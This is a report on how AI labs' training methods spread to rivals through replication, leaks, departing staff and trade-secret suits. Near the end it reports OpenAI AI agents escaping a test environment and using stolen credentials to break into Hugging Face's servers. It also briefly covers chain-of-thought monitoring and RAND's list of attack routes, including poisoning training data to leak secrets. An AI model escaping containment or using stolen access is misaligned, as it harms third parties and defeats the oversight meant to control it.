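The team also raised GRPO's cap on how much one update can increase a word's probability from 20% to 28%, and left the cap on decreases at 20%. Under the usual 20% cap, a word with a 1% chance of coming next can rise only to 1.2%, while a word with a 90% chance can rise all the way to 100%. With that cap, the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to some questions, which left GRPO little to compare.

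The change in weighting added one point but made training more stable. Ordinary GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across the group, so a word in a long answer counts for less than a word in a short one. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers and was penalized too little for long stretches of gibberish.

The largest gain came from selecting which problems to train on. As the model improved, it got every answer right on more and more problems, which then provided no training signal. The team kept drawing new problems until every problem in the batch had both right and wrong answers.

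The model was still five points behind DeepSeek's after the first four changes, and pulled ahead only with the fifth. Yu and colleagues published the result, their code and 17,000 maths problems 56 days after R1's release. Their run used half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. The gains in the table depend on the order in which the team added the changes, so selecting problems might have added fewer than eight points if it had come first.

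*DAPO* suggests that the R1 paper may have omitted critical details, but nobody outside DeepSeek knew whether its team had used the same fixes. Zhang and colleagues report that another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reached 48.1% from the same base model using the older algorithm PPO, after choosing suitable values for two of PPO's settings. The Skywork-OR1 team tried ignoring answers that hit the length limit, the change that gave ByteDance six points, and found no benefit in the later stages of training, when their limit was about 32,000 tokens. These results suggest that each team had to find a combination that worked with its own data, code and length limit, rather than one hidden trick that everyone needed. Finding that combination takes time even if no single step is difficult.

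### Engineering at scale

Finding that combination is harder than debugging ordinary software, because training can run without any error message and still produce a poor model. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow during training into large differences in the result. Reward on the training problems often had almost no relation to accuracy on new problems, so they watched other signs, including answer length and how varied the model's word choices were. Too little variety meant the model had stopped exploring, while excessive variety often came with gibberish.

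The open replications in Zhang and colleagues' survey applied reinforcement learning to models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. Large companies soon caught up with R1, however. The survey also lists ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 at 86.7% on AIME 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 85.7%, both above R1's 79.8%. Both companies had plenty of compute and engineers, and Alibaba had released a reasoning model before R1. The missing details seem to have delayed academic and open projects by months, and the companies most able to compete with DeepSeek by much less.

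### Tacit knowledge

Some of what an experienced team knows would be hard to publish even if the team wanted to. Sociologists call skill that its holders can't fully write down tacit knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied British laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had built in 1968 and kept secret for two years. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had the laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one common failure. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work.

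The experts didn't always know which details mattered. Collins describes a laboratory that passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One recipient found the machining impossible, while an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail. If an AI lab's internal documents have the same flaw, a rival that obtains them could waste months on unnecessary steps and still lack something that nobody thought to write down.

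The comparison with lasers is limited because software can be copied exactly, and a training program contains many of the choices that a paper leaves out. A rival with the code therefore needs much less help from the people who wrote it, but may still need them to adapt it to other hardware or explain why a run is failing.

### AlphaFold 2: from an outline to a full reproduction

AlphaFold 2 is an example of how far a capable team can get with only an outline of the method. DeepMind presented its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew that a single network went from a set of related protein sequences to a finished structure, that it used attention, and that the part producing the structure treated rotated copies of a molecule consistently. They didn't know the exact architecture, the training innovations,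 or the loss functions (formulas that measure a model's errors during training).

Academics led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used that outline to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. On a measure of how closely predictions matched the true structures, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, according to scores Epoch AI read off published charts. Missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold also used about half as much training compute (1.4 × 10²¹ operations, against 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2).

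DeepMind published the full method behind AlphaFold 2 on 15 July 2021. It also released the model's weights and the code for running it, but not the code for training it. Other scientists could predict protein structures with AlphaFold 2, but they couldn't retrain it on different data or test changes to its design. OpenFold, an academic project led from Columbia University, rebuilt the training code. In 2022, about a year after DeepMind published the method, OpenFold released a model trained from scratch that was about as accurate as the original.

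### Experiments and the new training run

A rival that has all the know-how still needs computing time for a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months. The leader keeps working during that time. If methods become three to ten times more efficient each year, the leader's efficiency would grow by another factor of 1.3 to 1.8 in those three months.

Three months is a reasonable figure for a method that changes pretraining, because a rival has to train a new base model to use it. Post-training methods can be much quicker to adopt. DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning runs for R1 took less than 12 days because the base model already existed. The rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models in about two weeks is plausible only if it started from a model it already had.

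A lab needs smaller runs before the main one to find out what works. The DAPO team, for example, had to test each change in training. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, even at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025 and could benefit a great deal from copying. Both spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, and Epoch AI infers from this that learning from others doesn't remove the need for experiments.

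That inference is sound but limited, because the spending figures don't separate experiments for copying rivals from experiments on the companies' own ideas. Copying may have saved MiniMax and Zhipu AI a great deal of money. Experiments also delay smaller labs more, because a lab with ten times the compute can test ten variants at once while its smaller rival tests them one after another.

### Whether AI agents remove the delay

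AI agents can now write training code, run it, read the error messages and try again, which is much of what the replication teams did by hand in 2025. If agents can do this cheaply, the details missing from a paper should matter less.

The most direct test is *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026), which gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it set one result to reproduce and a compute budget. When a paper's authors had released code, data and trained weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% without the weights, when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% without the code.

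The agents rarely ran out of compute, and failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part against numbers in the paper. Successful agents made such checks before using compute on the method. On the most expensive papers, the agents used 6.2% of their available compute and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, but those were different papers, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

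These results understate what the best agents could do in late 2026, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Older scores have gone out of date quickly. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the best score on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. But CORE-Bench gives the agent the original code to rerun, and a rival has the least to work out when it has the code. The same paper reports an early-2025 test of replicating machine-learning papers, in which the best agent scored 27% and humans scored 41%.

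*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) argues that replication requires open-ended exploration to infer what a paper left out, while developers have trained agents heavily on well-specified problems. It cites evidence that frontier agents are good at the engineering but struggle with many of the scientific aspects. To address this, the researchers trained an agent, Faraday, specifically to replicate papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its coding tool. If such training works well, the weakness may not last.

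Agents can already recover some of the knowledge that papers leave out. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studies the code of related papers, runs its own version, and uses the errors and scores to correct it. It also looks for practices that similar projects share, such as standard ways of preparing data. On 40 recent papers, its programs came within about 10% of the official code's performance on average. Li and colleagues call what the agent recovers tacit knowledge, but they use the term only for decisions that an agent can work out from related code and the results of its own runs. Much of that material is public code, which is scarce for methods that only a few frontier labs use, so a rival lab would have to rely on its own internal code.

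Even an agent that wrote perfect code in a minute would have to wait for some faults to appear during training. Several of the faults that ByteDance's team fixed, such as the loss of variety in the model's answers, appeared only as training went on. In all these tests, the agent also has a paper that describes the method and reports the result to aim for. OpenAI's rivals had no such paper in September 2024, so they had to work out the method before a person or an agent could start debugging it.

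## Leaks without theft, and the secrecy measures against them

In September 2024, OpenAI's rivals had no paper on o1 to work from, but they had rumours, press reports and the product itself. Every lab loses information without theft when researchers talk to friends at other companies, insiders talk to reporters, employees publish files by mistake, and customers study how a finished model behaves. Some of these leaks reveal part of a method, while others reveal only that a lab has something new, which can still prompt rivals to look for it.

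### Talk and press reports: the design of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or design. On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) described the model in detail in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for subscribers to their newsletter, SemiAnalysis. They had assembled the description from "many sources". The details soon appeared on Twitter and on Pastebin, a text-sharing site.

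According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, over ten times as many as GPT-3. It was a mixture of experts, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Only two experts processed any given word, so each word used roughly an eighth of the model.

Much of this had already circulated as rumor. On the Latent Space podcast in June 2023, the programmer George Hotz had described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each. That gives nearly the same total, 1.76 trillion, but half as many experts. The design details had apparently been garbled as the rumor spread, though OpenAI had published nothing to show which version was right. Patel had also outlined the design in January 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4 came out.

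This leak did include part of a training method. Patel and Wong described the network's design, the composition and amount of the training data, and how OpenAI divided the work among its chips. Researchers had published the idea of a mixture of experts years earlier, but rivals could now learn which version OpenAI had chosen for a very expensive training run, and so which experiments they could skip. They still had to write the code and make it work. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was keeping the design closed because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Tencent, ByteDance and others to have equally capable models soon.

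Press reports often contain much less. The 2023 stories about Q*, for example, revealed no method at all.

### Accidental publication: Mythos and Claude Code

Anthropic exposed unreleased material twice in one week in March 2026. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 March, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to the public. The blog's software made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error and closed access after Fortune contacted it.

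The files included a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. It described a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Opus, which was then Anthropic's largest. Anthropic had finished training the model, found it expensive to run, and planned to give it first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. The draft had two versions that differed only in the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

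Fortune's account of the files describes no training method. A rival could learn that Anthropic had trained a larger model and thought the results were much better, and roughly how it would sell the model. Knowing that a larger model had worked well might influence how a competitor used its own compute. The leak also revealed Anthropic's lead, which had been hidden because only Anthropic and a few early customers knew what the model could do.

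The second exposure, on 31 March, involved working code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which users install on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compact code a computer runs to the readable code programmers wrote. Anyone who downloaded the package could use the file to retrieve nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

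The leaked code was for a harness, the software around a model that directs its use of other tools and limits what it may do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, noted that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness and that a competitor could use the code to improve its own product. The model's weights did not leak. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that the files revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance.

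RAND's definition of algorithmic secrets includes harnesses, which are not training methods but ways to get better results from a finished model. Unlike the GPT-4 leak, this one gave rivals a complete implementation, including the details that a written description leaves out.

The secret's value is less clear. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* points out that OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its comparable harness. It suggests that OpenAI expects its advantage to come from its models and distribution, while Anthropic considered its harness valuable enough to keep closed. Competitors could also have studied the compact code Anthropic already shipped to every user, although that would have been slower.

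### What products and papers give away

Patel and Wong also show how an outsider can infer a model's design from its speed and price. A conventional "dense" model must read all its parameters from memory to produce each token. They estimated that a service must produce about 33 tokens a second to keep up with the fastest readers. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a dense model of that size would have to read about 67 terabytes a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the newest at the time, can together read only about 27. Yet OpenAI served GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per thousand tokens. Patel and Wong concluded that GPT-4 must use only some of its parameters for each token.

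The argument is sound but depends on the leaked information that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters. Without it, the model's speed and price would also have fitted a much smaller dense model. Nathan Lambert had this problem in 2024, when he guessed from o1's prices and published graphs that it used tree search.

In a more direct measurement, researchers extracted the embedding matrices of OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An embedding matrix is the table that links tokens to the numbers a model works with, and its width is one of the model's basic dimensions. The width is a real design detail, but a very small part of what a rival would need.

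A paper can disclose a full training method without attracting much attention, as DeepSeek's paper on GRPO did in February 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that conference drafts and grant applications can also describe methods, and that researchers may not recognise which details their employer wants to protect.

### RAND's survey of the routes

RAND's study is the broadest collection of expert opinion on how methods reach outsiders, lawfully or otherwise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists for a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. The study lists 44 techniques for obtaining a secret ("attack vectors") in nine categories, including stolen passwords, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and human intelligence.

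RAND carried over 38 of the 44 from its earlier study of model weights and added six for methods:

- drawing on what former employees know
- steering a friendly conversation towards secrets, which intelligence officers call elicitation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach

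Five of the six depend on someone seeing, hearing or remembering something. These five matter little for weights, which are far too large to memorise or photograph, but a small method can fit in a whiteboard diagram.

The specialists judged which techniques were feasible for five classes of adversary, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a leading state that spends years and up to $1 billion on one operation. They rated human routes highly feasible for every class. They judged exposed passwords and misconfigured systems similarly feasible to exploit, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. The Mythos files fit that description, since anyone could search the store that held them.

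These ratings are weaker evidence than they may seem. Each specialist answered yes or no about each technique, and RAND combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, so a high score means that most of the specialists thought an attack could work. It doesn't measure how often such attacks happen or how much of a method they reveal. Most of the specialists were also security experts. Three specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so few were well placed to judge how much of a training recipe a rival could reconstruct from a conversation at a party.

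AI tools have added a way for secrets to leak inside the labs. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a restricted team's code to an employee who has no permission to open it. The employee may not realise that the suggestion came from a secret project.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The breakthroughs he had in mind were in reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which he expected to keep progress going as labs ran out of text to train on. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a spy needed only to attend a San Francisco party or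 look through an office window.

The 24 months ended in June 2026. Chinese companies had one of the methods he described well before then, as DeepSeek and Moonshot published their recipes for reasoning models in January 2025, seven months after the forecast. The forecast was right if it meant only that China would soon have the method.

However, the public evidence doesn't show that the method leaked. DeepSeek had published GRPO four months before Aschenbrenner's essay. It then spent time on process reward models and tree search, which didn't work and which a well-placed informant could have warned it against. Both companies published after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. Rediscovery is enough to explain all of this. The theft of AI code from Google that Aschenbrenner cites took place in 2022 and 2023, so it can't confirm a forecast about later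 years.

A successful leak might leave no public trace, so the lack of evidence doesn't refute him either. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. DeepSeek's failed experiments fit that assumption poorly.

Once OpenAI had launched o1, better security would have done little to stop DeepSeek from working out the training for itself. Security could have helped only before the launch, when rivals didn't know that the method worked. Aschenbrenner expected more from secrecy, predicting that American labs would be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, with an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.

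### Delayed papers and restricted projects

Google DeepMind has responded by publishing more slowly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. If methods improve three- to tenfold a year, they improve 1.7- to 3.2-fold in six months, so the lab may well have moved on by the time a paper appears. Such a delay is most useful for methods that outsiders can't infer from a product. It would have done little to protect the idea behind o1, which DeepSeek matched in 130 days without a paper to work from.

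OpenAI has restricted which employees know about a project, a practice called "information tenting" that the Financial Times reported on in July 2025. During the development of o1, codenamed Strawberry, team members had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. The restrictions may have worked. News of Q* reached Reuters, but no rival released a reasoning model in the ten months between that report and OpenAI's own announcement. Rivals may also have known some details but not believed them enough to pay for large experiments.

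RAND calls this division of knowledge compartmentalisation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their five security levels, each meant to defeat one of the five classes of adversary. They illustrate how the levels differ with one request at an imaginary company. The training team has a secret recipe that greatly reduces the compute needed to train a model. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which data to collect next and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

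| Level | Adversary | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gains by compromising her account or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop | The recipe |
| 1 | One amateur, several days, $1,000 | She opens the training team's files, which any employee can read after logging in | The recipe and other teams' methods |
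| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's work |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | A member of the training team writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but repeated requests to other teams trigger an alert |
| 4 | A state agency: 100 people, a year, $10 million | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her copy | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced to her |
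| 5 | A leading state: 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; a security officer reviews the summary, and staff deliver it by hand on a storage device | The same, with no network connection to the training team |

The biggest change comes at level 2, where Dr. Chen stops receiving the recipe. This requires managers to ask whether a colleague needs the full document, but it doesn't require new technology. RAND considers most measures at this level inexpensive for the protection they give. Higher levels mainly protect against determined attackers, including employees who set out to collect secrets from several teams.

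Some measures at the higher levels address leaks directly. At level 4, the company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might relate to sensitive work, and bans AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. It also uses "canary traps", giving different people slightly altered versions of a recipe so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. At level 5, staff can't discuss the most sensitive methods outside approved rooms or work on them from home, and may have to live on site.

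Compartments don't stop members of the training team from talking about the recipe or taking their knowledge of it to a new employer. Compartments would not have prevented the Claude Code mistake either, because the people preparing the release needed the code for their work. A level 4 measure might have caught that mistake. Under this measure, the operating system labels sensitive files, tracks anything derived from them, and blocks copies to unapproved destinations.

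### Slower research

Nobody has published a measurement of how much these restrictions slow research. RAND expects the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how a company operates at levels 4 and 5. At level 5, a researcher can belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

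In ByteDance's DAPO experiments, the largest improvement came from using only problems that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Choosing the data this way depended on knowing how GRPO scores answers, so a data team that had received only a summary of the training method might not have thought of it. Dr. Chen has the same difficulty, because her summary answers the question she asked and she can't ask about details she doesn't know exist.

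In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth the slower research. He supposes that it slows research by 10%, and says it is better for America to keep 90% of its pace as a national advantage than to have every result leak at once and keep none of it. He also explains why a company might still refuse. A 10% slowdown loses about five weeks of progress a year. If methods normally improve threefold in a year, the methods of a lab with the restrictions improve 2.7-fold, and a competitor that started level but didn't adopt them finishes the year about 12% more efficient. He concludes that all labs should accept the restrictions together.

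His comparison assumes that secrets leak instantly without strong security and never leak with it. The o1 case falls in between, since rivals needed months to copy a product that OpenAI had publicly announced. The decision depends on how many extra months of exclusivity the restrictions provide, and there is no good estimate of that. RAND's specialists disagreed on much the same point. They generally agreed that strong security was both needed and expensive, but differed over whether a particular company's methods were valuable enough to justify it.

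### Less outside scrutiny, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a lab's systems are safe, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in 2026. A more bitter dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents both sides of the dispute.

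OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what information was involved.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to a letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its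 near-term corporate interests.

The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work. Safety information is also hard to separate from confidential information. One way to monitor a reasoning model is to read its chain of thought, but what developers reward in training partly determines whether that text stays readable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, mixed languages until the company added further training. Companies that want to check one another's commitments on monitoring may therefore have to discuss how they train their models, which they want to keep secret.

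Balesni's reported precaution resembles the summary that Dr. Chen receives at level 3. But in RAND's example, the team that owns the secret decides what to leave out, whereas Balesni appears to have removed the details himself. Without knowing OpenAI's rules or what he shared, outsiders can't tell whether he had the authority to do so.

The researchers wrote in their letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. RAND's framework already addresses part of this problem by including whistleblower channels, and protection for those who use them, in its level 2 measures. At the end of October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's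 models until independent oversight exists.

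## Researchers who change labs, and the civil trade-secret suits

Researchers who leave a lab still remember its training recipes, even if the lab limited who could read them. ByteDance's rule for choosing training problems fits in a sentence, so anyone on the team could have repeated it to a new employer from memory. Knowing what fails is useful too. A recruit who had seen tree search fail elsewhere could have saved DeepSeek the effort of trying it.

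An engineer who changes labs can remember how a training pipeline is structured and why, but has to copy the files to take its tens of thousands of lines of code. Trade-secret law protects memorized secrets as well as copied ones, but copying leaves traces that a company can use as evidence in court. The AI cases so far reflect this difference.

### What American law protects

The main American statute for civil cases is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which Elon Musk's AI company filed against a former engineer, quotes the definitions that matter. Almost any financial, scientific, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

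- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

To win, the owner must also show misappropriation, which includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. It also includes disclosing or using a secret without consent after obtaining it by improper means. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to keep the secret.

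The Act expressly excludes independent discovery and reverse engineering (studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works) from its definition of "improper means". A trade-secret owner publishes nothing but is protected only against wrongdoing, whereas a patent owner has to publish the invention and can then stop even someone who invents the same thing alone. If DeepSeek worked out reasoning training for itself, OpenAI has no trade-secret claim over that method, however much OpenAI spent finding it.

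A 2026 appeal made this limit more important. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the federal appeals court that covers California ordered a new trial in a dispute between two hardware companies, Comet and XP Power. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the claimed secrets could be lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. An AI lab that sues in California will therefore probably have to show that competitors couldn't readily have found its method. That may be difficult in a field where several companies reproduced o1 within months.

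Trade-secret law also doesn't protect general skill. A researcher who learned to recognise a failing training run at one lab can use that ability at the next. The boundary between skill and secret is vague, and it moves as methods become public. In mid-2024, the knowledge that a model needs room to reason for tens of thousands of tokens might have counted as a secret, but it became common knowledge after DeepSeek and Moonshot published their papers in January 2025.

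Companies have an incentive to define their trade secrets broadly. xAI claimed that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including its know-how. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in such disputes, cites two legal scholars who think trade-secret claims in AI tend to be too broad.

### California's rules on changing jobs

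Many employers use non-compete agreements, which bar a departing employee from joining a competitor for a fixed time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have major operations, enforces almost none of them. A researcher can therefore leave one of these companies and immediately start on the same problem at another.

A former employer might try to get the same result through trade-secret law by arguing that someone in such a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. Courts in many other states accept this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, but California courts don't. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces California's rule to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the court reasoned that accepting the argument would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another California court held that possessing a trade secret without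 using it is not misappropriation.

The federal Act has a similar limit. A court can restrict someone's new job based on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, but not merely on what they know.

In simplified form, the rules work out as follows.

| What moves | The researcher | The new employer |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | May use it freely | May benefit freely |
| A published method | May use it freely | May use it freely |
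| An undisclosed recipe, remembered | Still owes the old employer secrecy | Liable if it acquires the recipe knowing of the breach, or knowingly uses it |
| Copied files containing secrets | Probably liable for taking them | Not liable just for hiring the person who took them |

### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its model Grok, and his work gave him access to components across all the company's technology. xAI sued him on 28 August 2025.

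xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, with a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August. On his last day he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

xAI said it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of security logs. According to the company, Li then met its lawyers twice with his own lawyer present. He allegedly admitted, both aloud and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken files, renamed and compressed them, and deleted logs to hide what he had done. xAI also alleged that he changed the password to the account holding the files on the day its demand letter arrived, and later said he couldn't remember the new one. Li has denied wrongdoing.

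These allegations give details of the copying but are vague about what Li copied. The original complaint described the material only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's. xAI later alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code. The company claimed that the secrets could save competitors billions of dollars and "years of engineering effort". A saving of years is more plausible for a company's entire code than for any one method, given that DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days. The code would contain many methods, along with the implementation details that slowed down the teams replicating R1.

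On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin signed a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that doesn't decide whether the defendant is liable. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had already conceded that the judge would issue one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's material. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for any competitor or discuss it with a competitor's staff.

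While it lasted, the order restricted Li more than many non-competes would have, because it covered conversation as well as employment. Lin could impose it because xAI had evidence about files. If Li had left with the same knowledge but no files on his laptop, xAI would have had little evidence to show her.

OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never started work there. He also faced a criminal investigation, and the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, Tishler says that anything Li tells xAI could help prosecutors, but that if he stays silent, xAI could ask the civil court to draw conclusions from that. The civil suit was still pending in June 2026.

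### xAI v. OpenAI

Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had organised the departures to get xAI's secrets. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes most of the allegations about individuals, and OpenAI (2025) responded to several of them in its answer to the suit.

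| Former xAI staff | What xAI alleged | The connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded the entire source code to a personal cloud account | Never worked there; OpenAI denies receiving any code |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Copied source code to a personal device | Joined OpenAI, which says he deleted the code while still at xAI |
| A senior finance executive | Took his knowledge of xAI's data centres to a rival | Joined OpenAI, which says it first had contact with him weeks after he left xAI |
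| Two others | Kept work chats on their own devices and later shared them with an unidentified third party | No sign that OpenAI obtained the chats |
| One other | Tried and failed to open an xAI document on data centres | Made the attempt after starting at OpenAI |
| Two others | Nothing beyond changing jobs | Joined OpenAI |

xAI argued that OpenAI was behind this because several people had taken material at about the same time, and two of them had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The recruiter had also sent Li a link the day before the alleged upload, and xAI suggested that it led to cloud storage. OpenAI replied that the link led to a page about pay and benefits, where Li could not upload anything. It added that all new hires must agree not to bring in a former employer's confidential information.

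Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim, so the ruling did not settle who had taken what. Lin thought xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but she found allegations about OpenAI's own conduct "notably absent". xAI had given no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to take secrets, or that the former employees used any after joining OpenAI.

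xAI's success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Tishler notes that because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used his files through his work there. An owner that acts fast enough to keep a secret from reaching a competitor may then be unable to show that the competitor did anything wrong.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

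The revised complaint focused more on knowledge than on files. Its main allegation concerned a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report. xAI, which had released Grok 4 that July, alleged that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques that Li understood, and wanted him to reveal xAI's secrets.

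On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the suit again, this time permanently. She found no sign that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, she wrote, and a ruling for xAI could make them liable whenever they asked. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lin thought the complaint described at most passive receipt of information, which isn't misappropriation under the Act.

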